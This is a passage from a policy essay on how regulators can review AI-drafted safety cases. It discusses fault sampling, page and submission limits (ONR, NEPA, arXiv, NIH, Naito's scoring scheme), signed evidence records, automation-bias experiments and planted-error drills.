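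The other assumptions are also demanding. An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the human's answer at the end must be right. Alice can use only a few claims per step, because the computing that Bob might need grows very fast with the number of claims. Going from five claims to ten multiplies the upper limit on that computing by about 65,000. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the paper after three of them found an error in how the main theorem defined stability.

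If an argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it even when it is true. This is safer than accepting a false argument, but it would turn away some sound safety cases. The guarantee also holds on average over many debates, so it is useful for training an AI to be honest but much less useful for deciding whether a particular reactor is safe.

### After a sample fails

Reviewers need several methods because no single one suits every kind of fault:

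| Fault | What 40 random checks of 400 items would do | A better way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers or invented references throughout | Almost certainly find some | Software that checks every one |
| One laboratory's bad results | Probably find some, if the checks are spread out | The same |
| One out-of-date braking report | Find it 10% of the time | Choosing samples by risk |
| A conclusion that does not follow from sound evidence | Miss it | Reading the main argument in full |
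| A hazard that nobody listed | Miss it | An independent list of hazards, or a site visit |

Suppose reviewers find that one of the 40 sampled items is unsound. The best estimate is then that about ten of the 400 are unsound. If the company corrects that item and sends the document back, about nine faults remain, and reviewers checking a fresh sample of 40 would find at least one of them only about two times in three. Correcting only the faults found in a sample is therefore a poor way to repair a document.

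Dallas tells inspectors to pursue any weakness they find, because it is "most unlikely to be an isolated case". They should take more samples but look only for that weakness, which is quicker than a full check. ONR rates submissions green, amber or red. Inspectors should consider withholding permission if the rating is amber, and should withhold it if the rating is red. If a running plant depends on the rejected safety case, ONR can order the plant to shut down. ONR rates the document as submitted, so the company gets no credit for improvements that inspectors had to ask for. When a submission needs major changes, ONR is also supposed to find out why the company's own checks let it through.

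With an AI-written document, the company should do most of the extra searching. It can find the cause more easily than the regulator, and if the regulator did most of the searching, the company would have an incentive to submit a careless draft and let the reviewers find the mistakes. For example, if the drafting tool cited an old test report because its database was out of date, the company should check every citation that came from the database. The reviewer can then draw a new sample. If a model has rewritten the document in the meantime, the items that passed the first time need to be eligible for selection again.

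A fault in a critical claim should stop the approval even if it is the only fault in the sample. The regulator should set this rule before the review starts, because a reviewer who has just found such a fault will be under pressure to treat it as an exception.

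## Would limits on length or on the number of submissions help?

Checking a document's length takes no expertise, so a regulator could reject an overlong one before a qualified reviewer opens it. But a clerk enforcing a 150-page limit cannot tell whether the extra page in a 151-page safety case is padding or contains the only mention of a blocked fire exit.

### Asking for shorter safety cases

After investigating the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave tried to shorten military safety cases without setting a page limit. He recommended a single risk case for each type of aircraft, which staff would keep up to date throughout its life. It was to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED).

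Britain's nuclear regulator drew on his recommendations in ONR's guide for inspectors, which it rewrote in 2026. ONR lists nine qualities of its own, but each of Haddon-Cave's principles has a rough counterpart:

| Haddon-Cave's principle | What he had seen | ONR's version |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | Long, repetitive reports | Succinct language, and no excess detail in the main report |
| Home-grown | Consultants who might never have visited the aircraft | Contractors may do the work, but the company must understand it and involve the people who will use it |
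| Accessible | A Nimrod safety case that people could open in full from only one computer terminal | Users can easily reach the safety case and its references |
| Proportionate | Trivial hazards treated like catastrophic ones | More depth where the risk is greater |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language | Wording that suits the readers of each document |
| Document-lite | Piles of paperwork | A main report that makes sense by itself and points to the rest |

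ONR also wants a safety case to be complete, covering every mode of operation, fault and hazard, which makes it harder to keep short.

There is little sign that nuclear safety cases got shorter. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister, recommended a reset to "shorten safety cases overall". The industry would hardly have needed this if it had followed the advice Haddon-Cave gave 16 years earlier. Whether safety cases got better is harder to judge, because there is so little evidence about how well they work.

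Fingleton blamed some of the work on duplication. Defence nuclear sites have three layers of internal checks, and the later layers were re-examining technical details the first had already covered. Fingleton recommended giving each layer a different job, because a page limit would not fix the duplication.

ONR responded by merging two of its guides into one, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). It is also revising its broader assessment principles to discourage documentation that "diverts effort away from where it adds real value", according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*.

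Haddon-Cave, Fingleton and ONR all call for simpler or shorter documents, but none proposes a page limit. A binding cap on safety cases does not appear to be under serious discussion in Britain. The closest working example of such a cap is in American environmental law.

### The American page limit

Before US federal agencies approve a major project, they must publish an environmental impact statement or, when the effects are likely to be smaller, an environmental assessment. In 2023 Congress limited assessments to 75 pages and statements to 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects.

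Government rules from 1978 had already used these numbers, telling agencies that statements should normally be under 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Agencies mostly ignored them, and the White House office that oversaw the process found that statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged more than 600 pages. One likely reason was fear of lawsuits, since a court could overturn a project's approval if the agency had left something out, but not if it had included too much.

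The Supreme Court weakened that incentive in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway in Utah whose statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. The court told judges to give agencies much more freedom to decide what to study and in how much detail. If lawsuits were the main reason statements were so long, the ruling may shorten them more than the page limit does.

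The page limit also still allows long documents. It excludes citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving 400 pages into appendices. It is unclear how much material agencies have moved this way. Rules from 2020 defined a page as 500 words and did not count maps, graphs or tables. By that definition, 150 pages can hold 75,000 words, about the length of a novel.

In 2025 the White House office withdrew its government-wide rules, and agencies wrote their own. The Department of Energy's version requires an official to certify that the statement covers the most important matters and that anything left out or treated briefly was less important. This makes someone responsible for the cuts, but the official can sign without having seen the removed material.

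In July 2026, the NRC proposed a major rewrite of its environmental rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*). But for a reactor application, the page limit mostly restricts the wrong document. It applies to the impact statement, which NRC reviewers write, normally using the environmental report the applicant submits. It does not shorten that report or the much longer safety analysis, and reviewers have to read both.

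### Limits on the number of submissions

Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its screening and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, the effort of writing kept most people's output low, and volunteers restricted the few who submitted far more than others. In September, arXiv received a record number of submissions, nearly double the number two years earlier. Those submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for support, more than one for every five papers.

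theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, summarised how arXiv counts. The limit covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns.

The limit affects only a few very productive people, whereas most of the recent growth in mathematics papers came from new authors. September's mathematics authors could have submitted about 27,000 papers between them without exceeding the limit, more than three times as many as they did.

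The first results are consistent with this. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, about 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short for a fair test, and the number might have risen faster without the limit. The limit can be worthwhile even if the total keeps growing, because it prevents one person from taking up a large share of the volunteers' time.

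In 2025 arXiv tried a different restriction in computer science, where it now accepts review articles and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reported that arXiv was being flooded with these papers, many of them written with AI. The rule saves arXiv work, but journals and conferences still have to review the papers, and they are struggling with AI-written papers too.

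The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. One reason NIH gave was that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications, though it acknowledged that relatively few people average more than six a year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, an application counts towards the year in which an advisory council is due to consider it, so one from late September 2025 can count towards 2026, the first full year under the limit.

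How much a limit reduces the total depends on how many applications the most prolific researchers would otherwise submit. Suppose 9,900 researchers submit two applications each and 100 submit ten each. A limit of six per researcher removes 400 of the 20,800 applications, or about 2 per cent. If AI led those 100 people to submit 40 each, the same limit would remove 3,400 of 23,800, or about 14 per cent. The limit does little at first but protects NIH if extreme cases become more common. It also doesn't require anyone to detect which applications an AI wrote.

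A safety regulator could limit how often each company revises its safety case. In the earlier example of five companies that each issued a new version every three months, allowing one version a year would cut the time spent on full reviews from 60,000 hours to 15,000. But equipment changes during the year, and a company that had used its one revision would be running a plant that its safety case no longer described. The regulator would have to exempt changes that affect safety, which are the ones that take longest to review.

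### Naito's score, cap and waiting room

Limiting the number of submissions gives people a reason to put more into each one. Naito proposes a system to discourage this in fields such as patents, where anyone can apply. It scores each submission, caps reviewers' hours, and makes people wait if their submission scores too high. None of these steps requires judging whether the document is right.

The score is

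S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count that a computer can make, such as the number of pages or references, divided by the median for past submissions in the same field. Each w is a weight that the institution would estimate from its records of how long reviews take.

Safety cases make a convenient example, although Naito did not design the score for them. Suppose that the median safety case has 300 pages, 50 claims and 100 cited documents, and that all the weights are 1. A company submits one with 600 pages, 40 claims and 400 cited documents, so its score is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. Having fewer claims than usual doesn't lower the score, because the formula treats anything below the median as 1. Naito would take the medians from a fixed set of old submissions, preferably from before language models, so that the score doesn't become more lenient as everyone's documents grow.

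The cap limits the total time reviewers spend. If they have 100 hours a week and the submissions need 130, they do 100 hours of proper work and carry over the other 30. After a year, the backlog is 1,560 hours and a new submission waits nearly 16 weeks. The delay is unpleasant, but everyone can see it. If the reviewers instead rushed all 130 hours of work into 100, there would be no backlog, but the reviews would be worse and applicants might not notice.

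To keep the backlog from growing forever, Naito's system makes heavy documents more tiresome to submit. With a threshold of 4 and a base time of two hours, the company with a score of 8 must have someone sit in an office for four hours, because its score is twice the threshold. That person shows identification at the start and end, and receives a code that admits one document to the queue. A company that used software to generate 100,000 documents would still need people to sit through 100,000 waits. Naito requires time instead of money because a fee high enough to trouble a large company would shut out many other applicants. He presents the waiting room only to show that such a system is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands.

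### Three extra years

Naito ran 100,000 simulations, each with different assumptions about growth, to compare the system with only hiring and training more reviewers. In the median simulation, the load exceeded capacity in year 5 with hiring alone and in year 8 with the full system, and the median gain was three years.

The gain depends on how long the score keeps discouraging heavy submissions. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the system outlasted hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations, no matter how well it had worked at first. Naito thinks they might do so in one or two years, because rewriting a document to meet several numerical limits is an ordinary task for a language model.

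Nobody has tried the system, so the simulations show only what follows from Naito's assumptions. In the median simulation, half of the demand was still beyond the reviewers' capacity in year 10, compared with 82 per cent under hiring alone.

The plain limit on the number of submissions was the most reliable part. It kept the load within capacity for all 30 years, provided each submission took no more work than before. But this result follows directly from the assumptions, because Naito's reviewers started with at least half their time free and the limit allowed submissions to double at most. A regulator that is already fully occupied would not have this spare time.

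Waiting would do little to deter a company that wants to build a reactor. In one of Naito's examples, a submission is worth 10,000, the person waiting costs 30 an hour, and the score is twice the threshold. The base time would have to be more than 166 hours to make that submission unprofitable, and a reactor licence is worth far more than 10,000.

Capping reviewers' hours would suit a nuclear regulator better, but it conflicts with the NRC's current deadlines. An agency that caps hours has to let the queue grow when too much work arrives. If it also has to finish every review within 18 months, it must hire people or check less.

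### Denser text and longer appendices

Patent offices have tried to limit the size of applications with fees, and applicants have adapted. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th. After it introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, Naito reports, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, the descriptions accompanying the claims have been getting longer for two decades. The US patent office tried a firmer limit in 2007, automatically entitling applicants to only 25 claims, but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

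Shortening a document does not save reviewers time if the text becomes proportionately harder to read. A hundred pages at three minutes each take five hours, and so do 50 dense pages at six minutes each. In the scoring example, the company could condense its 600 pages to 300 and halve its score to 4, no longer above the threshold. But reviewers would still have to understand the same argument, with the same 400 supporting documents.

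Large companies are also likely to cope better with limits than small ones. They can pay people to wait, as Naito acknowledges, and they have senior engineers who know which details a reviewer doesn't need. A small company may find it safer to leave everything in. Language models could narrow this gap by helping small companies with the writing, but they would still need somebody to check the result.

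A safety case can be short without losing necessary detail if, as Cullen suggested, it points to the details instead of containing them. This works well for people who mainly need the argument, such as managers and operators. It also suits ONR's inspectors, who can read a short main report in full and then follow a few references to the end. The detail still has to be good, but nobody has to read all of it to find out what the company is claiming.

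A limit on the main report's length does not limit the material it cites, however, and padding in that material still makes faulty evidence harder to find by sampling. A regulator that caps the report's length should therefore also monitor the number of cited documents.

The regulator should also decide what the company must keep in the main report. A company that has to move 100 pages out of it will be tempted to start with the embarrassing ones. ONR expects a safety case to identify its own weaknesses and any unresolved safety issues, and a regulator could require these to appear in the main report. This would have helped with the Nimrod, because even a short report would have included the fatal hazard if it had listed the open hazards honestly.

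### Who checks the cuts?

Companies could meet a page limit with little effort, because a language model can shorten a document as easily as it can lengthen one. But even a small cut can remove words that a reviewer needs. Suppose the warehouse robot's safety case states that the robot stopped in all 200 trials "on dry concrete", and a model deletes the last three words to save space. The sentence is still true, but the reviewer is now less likely to notice that nobody tested the robot on a wet floor.

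To find such a cut, somebody has to compare the short version with the long one, which takes at least as long as reading the long one. The company's engineers should do this, because they know the system better than the regulator does and the company chose how much to write. If they skip the comparison, the company may just replace a long document that nobody fully understands with a short one that nobody fully understands.

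Software can partly check a shortened document by listing every numbered hazard, safety limit and recorded assumption in the long version that has no match in the short one. In Idaho, this comparison would probably have caught the missing reactor protection system if the model had been shortening a document that described it. The omission of "on dry concrete" would be harder to catch unless an engineer had recorded the dry floor as an assumption.

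ONR's guide already expects companies to be open about where they have used AI, including to draft text. If a company discloses that a model shortened its safety case, inspectors can ask for the long version and choose some of the deleted passages to read.

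## Would it help to make reviewers sign for specific evidence?

A reviewer who approves a safety case usually signs once, for the whole document. An institution could instead ask named reviewers to sign for claims individually, and to record which evidence they opened and what they checked in it. Everyone would treat unsigned claims as unchecked.

For the warehouse robot, the record might look like this (the names are fictional):

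| Claim | Evidence opened | What the reviewer checked | Decision | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot will stop before it hits a person | Braking report, issue 2, and the raw trial log | Counted 200 trials in the log; matched the software version to the robot in use | Accepted for dry floors only | A. Shah, braking engineer |
| The battery will not catch fire while charging | Laboratory report, issue 1 | Compared the charger in the test with the one in the warehouse | Accepted | L. Novak, electrical engineer |
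| Controlling the listed hazards makes the robot acceptably safe | Hazard list, workshop attendance sheet, floor plan | Wrote a separate list of hazards first; walked the robot's routes | Refused: a robot with a flat battery could block the fire exit | M. Reid, lead reviewer |

A manager who reads this record learns that nobody has accepted the robot for wet floors, which a single signature on the cover would hide. Such a record is also harder to sign without reading anything. To approve the Nimrod reports unread, QinetiQ's representative would have had to name documents and make up checks, and anyone could later have compared those entries with the reports.

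### What existing signatures attest

American aviation comes closest to this arrangement. The FAA authorises private engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to decide whether technical data complies with its rules. Some work for aircraft companies and others are independent consultants. Under the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), they must not sign until they have all the supporting data, understand it and have listed it on the form.

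On the FAA's *Form 8110-3 Statement of Compliance*, the engineer lists each report or drawing with its date and revision, and cites the exact paragraph of the regulations that it satisfies. By signing an older edition of the form, the engineer declares that the listed data "have been examined in accordance with established procedures and found to comply".

An engineer's approval can be narrow. In one example from the FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings*, the engineer approves the stress report and drawings for a helicopter cabinet, but only for structural strength, and adds that compliance with the rules on cabin interiors needs a separate approval. When several engineers sign one form, the list of items must show who approved each one.

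The form has no space for what the engineer did with each document, so an engineer who skimmed the stress report and one who redid its calculations would fill it in the same way. The robot's record has an extra column for this information.

A professional engineer's seal attests instead to the engineer's part in the work. American states, which license these engineers, generally let them seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", meaning their direct control. An engineer who first sees a design when it is finished should therefore not seal it, which is a problem for a company that gets complete drafts from a language model.

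An engineer's stamp on a drawing does not guarantee that anyone did the calculations. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A late change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a critical joint. The engineering firm had stamped drawings that showed the change, but nobody had worked out whether the joint would hold. The system held people responsible afterwards, when Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, but it did not prevent the collapse.

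### Courts and invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court already vouches that they have made reasonable enquiries into the law and the facts. In 2023 a New York lawyer signed a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented for a colleague. He had not read any of them, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. That year, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers who used AI to disclose it and certify that they had verified every citation.

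Cao credits such penalties with keeping lawyers careful but gives no figures for how often they check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public list of court decisions about invented citations, had recorded several hundred by the end of 2025. The threat of a fine was therefore not enough to stop invented citations, though the count does not show that the sanctions failed, because lawyers were using AI more and the list leaves out filings whose citations were sound.

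Courts also have an easier job than safety regulators. Anyone can quickly look up whether a cited case exists, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so. Most safety cases have no opponent with the same access and motive. Even in court, certifying that a cited case exists does not show that it supports the lawyer's argument.

### Does accountability make people check?

Much of the early research used flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges never were. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 out of six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction,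 students followed it about four times out of six.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduced such errors. According to the summary by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, people checked the aid more and made better decisions when the experimenters told them beforehand that they would be responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

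Airline pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students pick out targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

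Kupfer and colleagues ran their own test with 93 people, nearly all students, who acted as recruiters. In each of two tasks, a dashboard rated ten applicants and the participants chose five. The researchers planted three wrong ratings in each task, and participants could discover them only by opening an applicant's page. The researchers told one group that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They warned another group that similar systems had made errors.

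The responsibility message did not significantly increase checking, but the warning did on some measures. In the first task, people who received the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 10 in the responsibility group and 8 among those who received neither message. But they did not choose significantly better applicants, perhaps because the task was easy. All the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

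Kupfer and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier research, which found that people perform better when they must answer for how they decided, but not when they must answer only for the outcome. That finding is a good reason to ask signers what they checked. But it does not fully explain the study's result, because the responsibility group expected questions about its reasoning and still checked no more than the others.

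In the experiment closest to document review, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent 420 of a medical journal's reviewers a paper to which they had added eight weaknesses. They asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others to stay anonymous. The 221 who replied noticed two of the eight weaknesses on average, and Godlee and colleagues found that signing made no difference.

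At another journal, the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, signed reports scored about 5 per cent higher for quality than unsigned ones, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. The gain is small, and a quality score does not measure how many errors a reviewer found. Only 76 per cent of the reviewers there agreed to sign.

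These experiments give little reason to expect much from a signature at the bottom of a page. None of them tested signing for a listed piece of evidence, which requires more of the signer. If that kind of signature helps, it is most likely because reviewers expect to be asked about particular checks by someone who can tell whether they did them.

Accountability can also have unwanted effects. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people worked with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people sometimes decide worse because they anticipate what their audience wants. If a reviewer has to justify each signature to a manager who wants the project finished, accountability may lead to more approvals.

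### Planted errors

An institution can find out whether its signers read the evidence by planting errors in it. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener then learns that it was a test.

Airports also send people through with real objects. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The results show how much a planted test can reveal about a check that seems to be working, but they do not measure how well people read X-rays, because the tests covered searches of passengers as well as bags.

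Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for people who work with AI. An investigator secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice and sees whether the user rejects it. Some mistakes should be harder to spot than others. In a safety case, an easy one might be a wrong leak rate, and a harder one a safety limit presented as an operating range. Hunter and colleagues have not tested how well the drills work.

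Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a regulator plants ten errors in a safety case, and its reviewers find seven of them along with 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have probably found about 70 per cent of the real ones too. That would mean there were about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real errors, so about six remain.

That estimate is rough, because finding seven out of ten planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate of anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. There could therefore be as few as one remaining error or as many as 26. If the regulator pooled 100 planted errors from many reviews and its reviewers found 70, the range would narrow to 60 to 79 per cent. That is precise enough to judge a department, but few individual reviewers would ever see 100 planted errors.

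The drills take work and can cause harm. Somebody has to invent believable errors, list them and remove every one before the decision. A reviewer may spend a day on a false number or ask the applicant about it. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked, or learn to distrust good advice. They also consider some work, such as controlling nuclear weapons, too dangerous for live drills. A regulator could avoid most of the danger by planting errors in a copy of an old safety case, although reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

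### Records of what reviewers opened

A document system can record which files a reviewer opened and for how long. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants. The correlation was 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second, so the number of pages opened accounted for about 24 and 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

Records of what reviewers opened, and for how long, are better evidence of neglect than of care. If Shah signed for the braking report after having it open for 40 seconds, Shah did not read it, but 40 minutes would not prove that Shah did, since the report may have been open while Shah was away. These records are easy to collect, but reviewers may resent the surveillance, and those who know that a manager counts opened pages can simply open more. An auditor could learn more by picking a few signatures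 and asking the signers to explain what they found.

### A second reviewer working blind

Another option is to give some of the same evidence to a second reviewer who cannot see the first one's notes or decision. If the first finds 12 errors and the second finds ten, including six of the same ones, then the second has found half of the first one's errors. If the second has also found half of all errors, there are about 20. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain. This method needs no planted errors, but it underestimates the total if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

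If all eight weaknesses in the peer review experiment had been equally easy to notice, a second, independent reader would have raised the average number found from two to about 3.5.

The independence is important. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews deferred to automation as much as people working alone. Deciding before seeing someone else's answer also helps. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged defendants with the help of an AI that was wrong. They were more accurate if they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

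Reviewing everything twice doubles the hours. If a second reviewer instead checks one item in ten, chosen after the first reviewer has signed, the hours rise by about 10 per cent and any signature might still be checked.

### One more form to fill in

Reviewers could easily turn these records into another routine. An engineer with 400 lines to complete will soon copy "checked against report" from one line to the next, and a language model could fill in all 400. The FAA's handbook lists common mistakes on its form, such as missing revision numbers and unticked boxes. Those mistakes are easy to find, so a busy supervisor may correct them and never ask whether the engineer understood the stress report.

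Each entry should therefore include something a reviewer would learn only by doing the check, such as how many of the braking trials took place on a wet floor. A model with access to the files could also find that number, so the institution would still need to question some signers. It could also ask reviewers to sign only for the evidence on which the main safety claims depend, which would give them more time for each entry.

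A refusal must also have consequences. Jarmak points out that an advisory review can record a rejection while the work goes ahead anyway. Reid's refusal in the robot's record achieves little if the warehouse can still switch the robot on.

### Blame without power

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the company behind the system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

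A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Hunter and colleagues present the crash as an example of a human relying too much on AI, and quote a finding that the software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the safety driver had watched the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but had not designed the software or decided that one person should watch it for hours.

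Detailed signatures could make this worse, because they show exactly whom to blame. If a manager allows a reviewer only 20 minutes for the braking report and the robot later hurts someone, the reviewer who signed for it will look careless.

The FAA's rules address part of this problem. Its engineering representatives may decline to approve any part of the data if they give their reasons. Nobody may pressure them to approve data they have not had enough time to review, and they must report anyone who tries. However, they are personally liable under ordinary law, and the handbook warns that the FAA cannot protect them from the consequences of their findings.

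Engineers who sign on the FAA's behalf inside large companies have further protections, which Congress required in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes. Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees* reports that these companies must survey the engineers anonymously every year about pressure and give them a direct line to the agency. The FAA's *N 8100.19* treats changing an engineer's pay, duties or place of work as interference if it is done in reprisal for raising a concern.

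At the same time, the FAA is moving authority from individuals to companies. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes the agency's explanation that managing organisations is "more efficient" than managing many individuals. An article reproduced in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???* objects that more signers will then depend for their pay and promotion on the company whose work they approve. That worry is reasonable because, although consultants also need their clients' money, they can lose one client and keep working.

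A right to refuse also means little if a manager can pass the file to a more agreeable reviewer, so the record should keep every refusal next to any later approval. The manager who sets the deadline could also sign for the time allowed. If the review then fails because 20 minutes was too short, the record will show who set that limit.

### Who signs for the whole argument?

A safety case can be wrong as a whole even if every item in it has a valid signature. For example, separate signatures on Boeing's documents about MCAS would not have helped anyone understand the complete function.

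The FAA's forms have this limitation by design, since a signature on them approves data rather than an aircraft. The agency's "management" representatives confirm that the technical representatives have made all the necessary findings, but their own role is not technical. They can report a missing signature, but it isn't their job to judge whether the signed parts together make a safe aircraft.

Somebody therefore has to sign for the argument itself, as Reid does in the third row of the robot's record. That person should read the main argument in full and have the authority to reject the safety case even if every other row is marked "accepted".

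It is harder to say what Reid can honestly attest with this signature. Jordan Ascher, a policy lawyer, discusses a similar problem in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check that it is consistent with all of them. Likewise, Reid can't verify that the company has found every hazard, but can sign for having walked the routes, read the incident file and compared the company's list with an independent one. If a hazard turns up later, the next reviewer can see from the record how Reid searched and improve on that method.

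### When signers run out

Detailed signatures take up the time of reviewers, who are already scarce. Suppose that a proper check takes 30 minutes and that a regulator limits each reviewer to signing for ten items a day. That leaves about three hours of an eight-hour day for questions, meetings and notes. A safety case with 400 items would then take one reviewer 40 working days. Without a limit, a reviewer could sign for 80 items a day, or one every six minutes.

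A daily limit on signatures makes it harder for managers to clear a backlog by asking reviewers to sign faster. Ascher makes a related argument that when government agencies draft rules with AI, people's capacity to review the text should be a "rate-limiting factor" on how much of it the agencies use. The limit would need to vary with the work, because a training record may take five minutes to review and a fire calculation a week. It also wouldn't help train more engineers.

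If the regulator has only ten reviewer-days for the robot's successor, its reviewers can sign for 100 of 400 items. They would have to choose the most important ones and perhaps a few at random. The other 300 would stay on the list unsigned, and the official who decides whether the robot may operate would know that nobody at the regulator had checked them.
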